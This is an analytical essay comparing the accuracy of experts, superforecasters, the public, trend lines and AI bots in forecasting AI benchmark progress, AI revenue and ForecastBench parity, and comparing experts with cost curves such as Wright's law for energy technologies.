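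The experts could also have given more probability to high scores because they were less certain. Suppose two forecasters both expect a score of 60, but one uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and the other uses 25. If the score turns out to be 78, the first had given a 4% chance to a result at least that high and the second 24%, although neither foresaw it better. There is some reason to suspect that this happened, because Astral Codex Ten quotes the original tournament report as finding "little or no separation" between the groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030. If the experts had understood the causes of progress much better, one would expect the gap to widen over the extra six years. Admitting more uncertainty about a fast-moving field is still a merit in a forecaster, but generalists can learn to do it without studying machine learning.

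Forecasts of training costs offer a better test of whether the experts understood what was driving progress. Participants estimated how much developers would spend on the most expensive training run. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates from Epoch AI:

| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
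| Growth per year | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |

The experts' starting figure matches Epoch's estimate. It is also close to the $63 million that a leak suggested for GPT-4, which by 2023 made the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 look too low. But the experts' growth rates were far below Epoch's. Six years of growth from $60 million gives roughly $85 million to $180 million at the experts' rates, and roughly $350 million to $3 billion at Epoch's. The experts seem to have known the current state of the field better than the superforecasters did, but not to have foreseen how quickly companies would raise their spending. Too few AI experts answered to be compared separately, so this comparison includes experts from every field, and the AI experts alone may have done better.

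An analyst can't tell from the written arguments whether the experts or the superforecasters gave better reasons, because each team wrote a joint summary. In Hadshar's overview of the teams' arguments about when advanced AI would arrive, people who expected it early said that recent progress was impressive and that models might keep improving as developers made them larger. Those are good reasons in hindsight. Some also mentioned quantum computing, which had nothing to do with the benchmark results.

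McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought the latest advances were the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed the news would have seen people overrate AI for 75 years. The superforecasters were misled by the usual advice to start from past frequencies, because past failed promises were a poor guide to the next two years of benchmark scores. Some teams also argued that Metaculus forecasts of AI were too optimistic, but Prieto's results on benchmarks later contradicted this.

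The AI experts probably had an advantage on near-term benchmark questions, mostly because they knew what the newest models could already do and took larger changes seriously. The size of the advantage is very uncertain, and these results give little reason to think it extends to questions about chip factories or Chinese export policy.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whom to believe about the distant future. Hadshar gives the median probabilities that AI would cause a disaster by 2100:

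| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | 3% | 0.38% |

Waiting will hardly help to decide between these figures. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given the correct answer on extinction a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence for either side. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had named slow feedback and the lack of good short-term proxies as the main obstacles to forecasting such risks.

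The people who did best on the 38 resolved short-run questions disagreed about the risk of extinction, so their accuracy gives no reason to favor one view of that risk over another. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% margin of about ±0.15. The true link could be somewhat stronger, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imperfectly and this noise weakens any correlation:

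measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

If the reliability were 0.4, for example, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.24 would mean that accuracy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's beliefs. So the results rule out a strong link in either direction. They don't support dismissing people who worry about AI as poor forecasters, or claiming that the best forecasters share the worry.

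Accuracy on AI questions could still be related to beliefs about AI risk even if overall accuracy is not, because most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI. The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to both the benchmark results and catastrophe, which is consistent with such a link. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and someone can expect AI systems to score well on benchmarks without expecting them to cause a catastrophe.

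Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk, but this is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that they may simply know each other's opinions, because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

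The long-run figures are also less precise than they look. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2100. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as the same growth. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The AI experts' answers were even less consistent, at 5% by 2100 and 15% by 2070. In each group the same number of people answered both questions, so some of them almost certainly contradicted themselves. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, which may have made people careless.

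Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will embarrass them. But it also fits people who sincerely believe that AI becomes dangerous only once it exceeds human ability, which would give them no reason to forecast disaster by 2024. The near-zero correlations are consistent with both explanations.

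More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, though the experts' figure is the median of just five people. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

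## Forecasts of AI progress made since late 2024

By the end of 2024, most people who forecast AI knew that the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 had been too low. If they had learned from this, their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 should have been more accurate, or perhaps too high. The largest set of these forecasts with known outcomes comes from AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, which invited its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year.

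### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Epoch AI, AI Digest and AI Futures Project analysed the answers together. Most of the 421 participants had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey at about the same time gave this an even chance of happening by 2042. Three quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

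The survey covered five benchmarks of skills that are useful in AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a human expert.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real Python projects.
- Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document.
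- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems.

OpenAI published the first results of its model o3 while the survey was open, so three of the starting scores below have a second figure that includes o3.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
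| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the higher starting figures would have missed by 30. Four of the five medians were still too low, two of them only slightly, and the largest miss was 20 points. By comparison, the Hypermind crowd missed by 38 points on MATH in 2022. Epoch AI doesn't compare the forecasts with a trend extrapolation, and FrontierMath was too new to have much of a trend.

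The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. Participants who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards had a median about 10% above it. Combining the two groups cancelled most of the error. In May 2025, with seven months to go, the Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey expected a score clearly above 50%, which was a larger overestimate than the later group's.

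Some of the results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from a model tested on only five of the seven problems, and two newer models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score is for a somewhat different test from the one people forecast.

Many participants explained their low forecasts for Cybench by saying that the tasks were hard, and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, participants reasoned that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum after an early jump. Both arguments were sensible, but the score stopped rising sooner than participants expected.

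Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That is good calibration, and clearly better than that of the Hypermind crowd, whose 90% interval for MMLU in 2022 ended below the result. But the more than one hundred participants were all forecasting the same five numbers, so this is at most five independent tests, and a single unusual year could have put all five results outside most people's ranges.

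### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The other half of the survey was about AI's effects outside benchmarks, and here the forecasts were much worse.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
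| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating from low to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating from medium to high | Medium | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

About half of the revenue error was already present in the starting figure. AI Digest's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast can be separated into a starting value and a growth factor:

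- Forecast: 4.7 × 3.4 = $16 billion
- The same growth from the correct start: 6.4 × 3.4 = $21.8 billion
- Actual: 6.4 × 4.75 = $30.4 billion

Correcting the starting figure raises the forecast by a factor of 1.36, and correcting the growth raises it by a further factor of 1.40. Even with the right starting figure, these unusually bullish participants would have underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow.

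The same forecasters overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow, and a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate. Some expected job losses and fears about safety to make AI a leading public issue within the year. Prieto found a similar mix of errors in the Metaculus tournament, where the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the number of research papers.

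Forecasts of the three risk ratings that resolved had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%. This is a very small sample, and OpenAI both sets the ratings and wrote the rules for them. The largest miss, on biological and similar risks, seems to have come partly from how people applied those rules. OpenAI's "high" rating required a model to either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat. Many participants argued that models would not devise truly novel threats. They may well have been right, but either condition was enough, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the second.

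### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. They scored slightly lower on the five benchmarks, averaging −0.014 against +0.059 for the group with longer timelines. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI gives a p-value of 0.39 for the difference, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.24 for the advantage of the group with longer timelines. Any real difference is therefore probably small compared with the differences between individuals.

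One reason is that neither high nor low forecasts were consistently more accurate. High forecasts were more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Another reason is that the forecasts covered a short time span. People who disagree by ten years about when machines will surpass humans may disagree by only a few points about next year's scores.

People can also have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a company founder who expects the same developments to take several decades. They disagree about how much benchmark gains mean for real-world work, so even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would not show which of them is right about the 2030s.

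The survey also included few sceptics. Nine in ten participants expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2040, so the "long" timelines in the survey are short by the standards of most AI researchers.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI adds to what people can do). The questions run to the end of the year, but early signs suggest forecasts of AI's programming ability were again too low.

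Several of these forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a blog post from early 2026, describes a forecast of the record 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The record was about five hours when the forecast was made, and had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and a month later considered even that too low.

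The play-money prediction market Manifold has a question taken from the AI Digest survey, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Traders gave a 53% chance that the answer would be under four months. Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference within a year. A five-hour time horizon would grow to 40 hours if it doubled every four months, but only to 20 if it doubled every six.

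Staff at the AI Futures Project, who helped design the survey, were also surprised. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI's ability to program on its own had advanced faster over the previous three to five months than they expected. They are among the best-known advocates of short timelines, so general scepticism about AI doesn't explain their surprise.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

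The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of specialists and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Unlike the AI Digest survey, LEAP includes a separate group of superforecasters. In the second wave, between August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

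The panel's 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Because fewer than half came from computer science or industry, the expert median may differ from that of machine-learning researchers alone.

Most of LEAP's questions are about later years. Three already have outcomes informative enough to compare with the forecasts, though none has reached its final resolution:

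| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | Not published with the experts' figure | Not published with the experts' figure | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Parity claimed in July 2026 |

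LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 expected AI to score 14% on it in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts expected.

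The miss is real, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If ten such models made independent attempts, at least one would do so about 39% of the time. The same gap between a typical result and a record may explain some of the misses in the Metaculus tournament, and it widens as more companies compete.

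### A starting point that was out of date

The time-horizon forecasts look good so far, because 3 hours 6 minutes is close to all three medians. But the question runs until the end of the year, and the record reached that level in early May. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May and received a starting figure of 1.5 hours. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the remaining 8.4 months implies this doubling time:

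8.4 ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 7.1 months

The experts' median thus implies a pace slightly slower than the long-run trend. Their starting figure was a larger problem. Anthropic had already launched Mythos Preview when the survey opened, but METR did not add its result to the public table until 8 May. If the record grew from that result at the experts' pace, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, almost twice their forecast.

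The panel also forecast when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The experts' median forecast was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. If the record kept doubling every 7.1 months, it would pass eight hours around the end of February 2027. All three groups either relied on the old figure or expected a marked slowdown. A slowdown this early would depart from the trend since 2019.

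Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on this question and on ForecastBench, whereas in 2022 the experts had expected faster progress. This reversal doesn't hold on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute says the two groups mostly agree, and that experts still tend to predict more progress where they differ. But superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's overall impact more than experts have. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panel members twice rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

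This suggests that superforecasters have been catching up with specialists, and that both groups still underestimate progress on programming benchmarks. Two of the three questions in the table test closely related abilities, so they are weak evidence of a general bias.

### Biological risk and errors about the present

Outdated views of current models seem to have caused larger errors in forecasts about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* on 1 July 2025. In the study, biology experts and superforecasters estimated when a large language model would match virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Their estimates were too late. Epoch AI cites the study as evidence that both groups "drastically" underestimated how much help models could give, and connects it with the AI Digest participants' low forecast for OpenAI's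 biological rating.

A forecast of this kind combines an estimate of where models stand with an estimate of how fast they improve:

years to go = (level required − present level) ÷ improvement per year

Suppose virologists score 40 on a test, and a forecaster believes that models score 20 and gain 4 points a year. The forecaster would predict that models will match virologists in five years. If models already score 40, that forecast is five years too late, even if the forecaster understands the pace of AI research. No estimate of the yearly gain could have corrected the error, because the forecaster started from the wrong score.

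Part of the error here was about what models could already do, because they had reached the virologists' level on the test by the time the study came out. Some respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers similarly gave future dates for milestones that AI had already met. Knowing biology doesn't prevent this mistake, because virologists have to put the question to a recent model before they can judge whether its advice is good.

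Mistakes about what AI can already do are much easier to fix than mistakes about what it will do later. Before asking a panel when AI will match a specialist, an organiser can give the newest models the test and show everyone the scores. This would have helped the superforecasters at least as much as the biologists, since anyone can read a table of results. The scores would not show how dangerous the models are, because answering questions about a failed procedure is different from carrying one out, and people who were wrong about the test may still have been right about the risk.

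### When AI would match the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from public series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts, so a model can't have learned them in training.

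In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The models had already passed the public. Three months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the lead at 0.017. The best model had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, from 0.117 to 0.102, so a straight line gave:

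0.017 ÷ 0.015 = 1.1 years

Counting from October 2025, when the leading model made its forecasts, this implies a date in late 2026. Bastani and colleagues forecast parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The LEAP panel's median dates, published in February 2026, were all later than November 2027.

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, searches for news, divides a question into smaller ones and combines several language models. It was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

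The straight line did better than experts, superforecasters and the public, although the panel had answered a harder question. Parity means only that the data don't show a clear difference in accuracy between a system and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Google DeepMind's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour would appear about one time in seven. The superforecasters may still be more accurate, but this gap isn't enough to show it.

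### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had already disputed what such a result would mean. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) appeared before the July announcement and criticised how people were reading the LEAP forecasts. Many superforecasters who predicted an early win for AI also thought that the benchmark's design made one likely. They raised several problems:

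- The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have not answered the newer questions.
- Many questions depend on data that machines can look up faster than people.
- Many systems take part every two weeks, so one may eventually get ahead by luck.

The most serious problem is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the questions put to the latest models. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. A score of 0.10 on questions where forecasters typically get 0.15 counts as better than 0.08 where they typically get 0.09. The adjustment is reasonable, but its error grows as the questions move further from those of 2024, and the disputed lead is now very small. The institute has the same reservation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

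Luck is a weaker explanation, at least for dataset questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for those questions. A single lucky entry could not account for that, although the submissions share methods and underlying models and so are not 17 independent successes.

Systems do have an advantage in looking up data, but whether that is a flaw depends on what the forecasts are for. If a minister wants to know next year's chip imports, a system that finds the right table and extends it correctly has done the job. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most questions resolved so far are short-term. This matters more, because skill over a few weeks may not carry over to forecasts two years ahead. The company also notes that ForecastBench leaves out teamwork, revised forecasts and the choice of questions, which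 are much of what its customers pay for.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus has avoided the problem of old forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. A team of ten "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their track record, competes with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and compares the two results. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

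| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus reports a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, which came from 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. For the summer season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so luck could easily explain the difference. This agrees with ForecastBench and is stronger evidence because nobody had to adjust for different questions.

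The best individual human forecasters were still slightly ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. But an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open competition, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says he changed his mind about AI forecasters within a year, although he has also been working with the forecasting start-up Preseen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Such stories are weak evidence, because people who lost their $35 seldom tell anyone. Some academic papers make similar claims after testing models on questions that have already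 resolved. *AI Forecasting in 2026* distrusts those results, since information about the outcome can easily leak into a model's training or searches.

### Can machines forecast AI progress?

Most of the questions in these contests have nothing to do with AI progress. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both the best human forecasters and the best machines have kept underestimating it. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and the blog counts this as a miss. (The Millennium Problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.)

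Specialists disagree about what such misses mean. Some think they amount to one large error, because AI's abilities tend to improve together, and expect forecasts to do better once this unusual period ends. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. The AI Digest results support a position between these two. People who expected rapid progress forecast benchmark scores well in 2025, but those with the shortest timelines had no advantage over the rest.

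AI forecasting systems may share the caution of good human forecasters. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for wars and elections, but it would tend to make forecasts of AI benchmarks too low. The leading bots come from other developers and may use different instructions. Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises every AI-related estimate without working out what the assumption implies.

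AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, such as how many chips China would make with and without a ban on machine exports. When the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff believe the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters.

Even so, machine forecasters provide a new baseline for comparing specialists with generalists. A bot is an extreme generalist that can process far more published material than any person but has no access to a company's unpublished results. If AI researchers beat a good bot on benchmark questions, they probably know or understand something that isn't in the public record, and a government should pay for their advice. Otherwise, their forecasts add little to what the government could get from a bot in minutes.

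The baseline should come from a few good systems, because adding more does not reliably help. In the summer season, the top ten bots combined almost matched the Pros, but all 274 combined scored −12.08. The weaker bots evidently shared errors that averaging could not remove.

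## Technology forecasts outside AI

Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and simple trend lines have often been as accurate as their forecasts. If people made the same mistakes about batteries and weapons, the cause is probably how people forecast technology in general. Forecasting records for other technologies also go back further than those for AI, and include forecasts for more than twenty years ahead.

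### SciCast, a market that linked its questions

SciCast was a public prediction market for science and technology. George Mason University opened it in January 2014 with money from IARPA, which had also sponsored the tournament that produced the superforecasters. According to the university's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014), one question was whether Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017. The market's estimate at the launch was slightly above 50%.

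Anyone who disagreed could move the probability. The research behind SciCast used market scoring rules, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. Each trader receives the difference between the score of the new forecast and the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves a probability from p to q receives:

- b × ln(q ÷ p) if the event happens
- b × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it does not

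The constant b scales the gains and losses. If b is 100, a forecaster who raises a forecast from 50% to 60% gains 18 points if the event happens and loses 22 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects to gain two points on average, while someone who believes it is 50% expects to lose two.

Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, in *SciCast*, describe the site as a "combinatorial" market, which means that traders could also forecast how one question depended on another. Suppose regulators have a 40% chance of allowing long drone flights, and the chance of drone deliveries is 80% if they do and 30% if they don't. The overall chance of deliveries is then:

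0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%

If a trader with news about the regulators raises the first figure to 70%, the chance of deliveries rises to 65%, even though nobody has traded on deliveries. An engineer who knows nothing about regulation can leave that figure alone and trade on the 80%. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations of answers, too many to track separately. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) therefore uses a Bayesian network, which records the direct links between questions and calculates the other probabilities from them.

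IARPA's claims for SciCast's accuracy are hard to interpret. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports more than 10,000 participants, more than 700 questions, and accuracy that beat benchmarks "by up to 40%". A 40% gain would cut a benchmark Brier score of 0.20 to 0.12, but "up to 40%" would still be true if most gains were close to zero. The number of questions also doesn't show how many forecasts were scored. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the project had lost its main funding and was on hiatus by January 2016, almost two years before the deadline of the Amazon question.

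IARPA also says that a prediction market is more accurate than a collection of opinions, though this depends on how the organisers combine the opinions. A simple average is easy to beat, but the best polls in the geopolitical tournament often did at least as well as markets.

SciCast is a good example of how to combine specialists' knowledge, but none of IARPA's three headline figures measures how much that knowledge helped, because none compares specialists with other participants in the specialists' own fields. Such a comparison would be difficult in any market where people choose which questions to trade on. A chemist who made a profit on chemistry questions might know more chemistry than the other traders, or might have traded only when the price looked obviously wrong.

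### Specialists and cost curves

Energy researchers have compared specialists with simple statistical rules more directly. They often use expert elicitation, a structured survey or interview in which specialists give a range as well as a central estimate for a future cost. The statistical alternative is to extend the past fall in costs, usually with one of two formulas:

- Wright's law: cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)
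- Moore's law, in its general form: cost = c × e^(−gt), where t is time

Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the law's exponent, b, is 0.32, that percentage is 20%. Under Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much is made. When cumulative production grows at a steady continuous rate h, the two laws give the same cost path, with costs falling at a continuous rate g = b × h. They differ when the growth rate of cumulative production changes.

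*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on the costs of 62 technologies. It used hindcasting, fitting each law to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared four models of this kind with specialists on six energy technologies for which they had both specialists' forecasts and observed costs. For each technology, they produced model forecasts from various past years, then compared the models' and specialists' forecasts with costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

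CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' median forecasts were closer to the true costs than the specialists' for five of the six technologies. Each forecast also had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the specialists' did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also report, in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, that specialists' technology forecasts in general are often "seriously overconfident".

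Five wins out of six are weaker evidence than they sound. If each side had an even chance on each technology, the models would win at least five about 11% of the time, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together. The specialists also made their forecasts in advance, whereas the researchers ran the models afterwards, when they already knew that this type of curve had worked well. This probably gave the models only a modest advantage, because Wright proposed his law in 1936, so Meng and colleagues didn't invent a formula to fit the results. They don't claim that models are better in general, and for a new technology with no cost data, a specialist may be the only source of a forecast.

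For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both specialists and models were above the actual cost, so both groups underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that no curve fitted to earlier years could have captured. The cost of wind power, for example, fell far faster after 2015 than specialists surveyed that year had expected. Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, calls the size of the fall "an historical anomaly".

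The forecasts for batteries were worse. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, an article on electric trucks, cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts. A curve fitted to them put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The individual forecasts varied widely, so some specialists must have been much closer than the curve.

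The same article recommends Wright's law instead, and its own forecast shows where that method is weak. Battery costs have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year. If both trends continued from $100 in 2024, the price in 2050 would be:

100 × 0.72^(26 × log₂ 1.6) ≈ $0.30

The article forecasts a price of $27, which requires only four more doublings. Those would take about six years at 60% growth, so the forecast must assume that growth slows sharply. That is sensible, since nobody expects batteries to cost 30 cents. But the date then depends mostly on someone's judgment about future production, which Wright's law doesn't predict.

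Specialists may also avoid forecasts that sound absurd. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. That is about 15% a year, slower than the 20% a year implied by the battery trends above. Gambhir's explanation would apply equally to a researcher in 2021 who privately expected language models to score 50% on MATH.

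More elaborate models can also be too pessimistic, because they rely on many assumptions about costs and growth, any of which may be pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most models of energy and the economy have overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how much of it countries would install.

Experts sometimes overestimate progress too. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected much cheaper hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world got. Both industries were young, and Wright's law predicts no fall in cost for a technology that hardly anyone builds. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this problem for water electrolysis, which makes hydrogen with electricity. Estimates of how fast its costs fall with experience are scarce and uncertain, and it is unclear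 whose experience counts. If manufacturers in one region learn from every plant in the world, their costs fall with world production, but if trade barriers keep knowledge local, only production in their region lowers costs. The ASML comparison for Chinese lithography has a similar problem, because it depends on how much of ASML's experience Chinese engineers can acquire.

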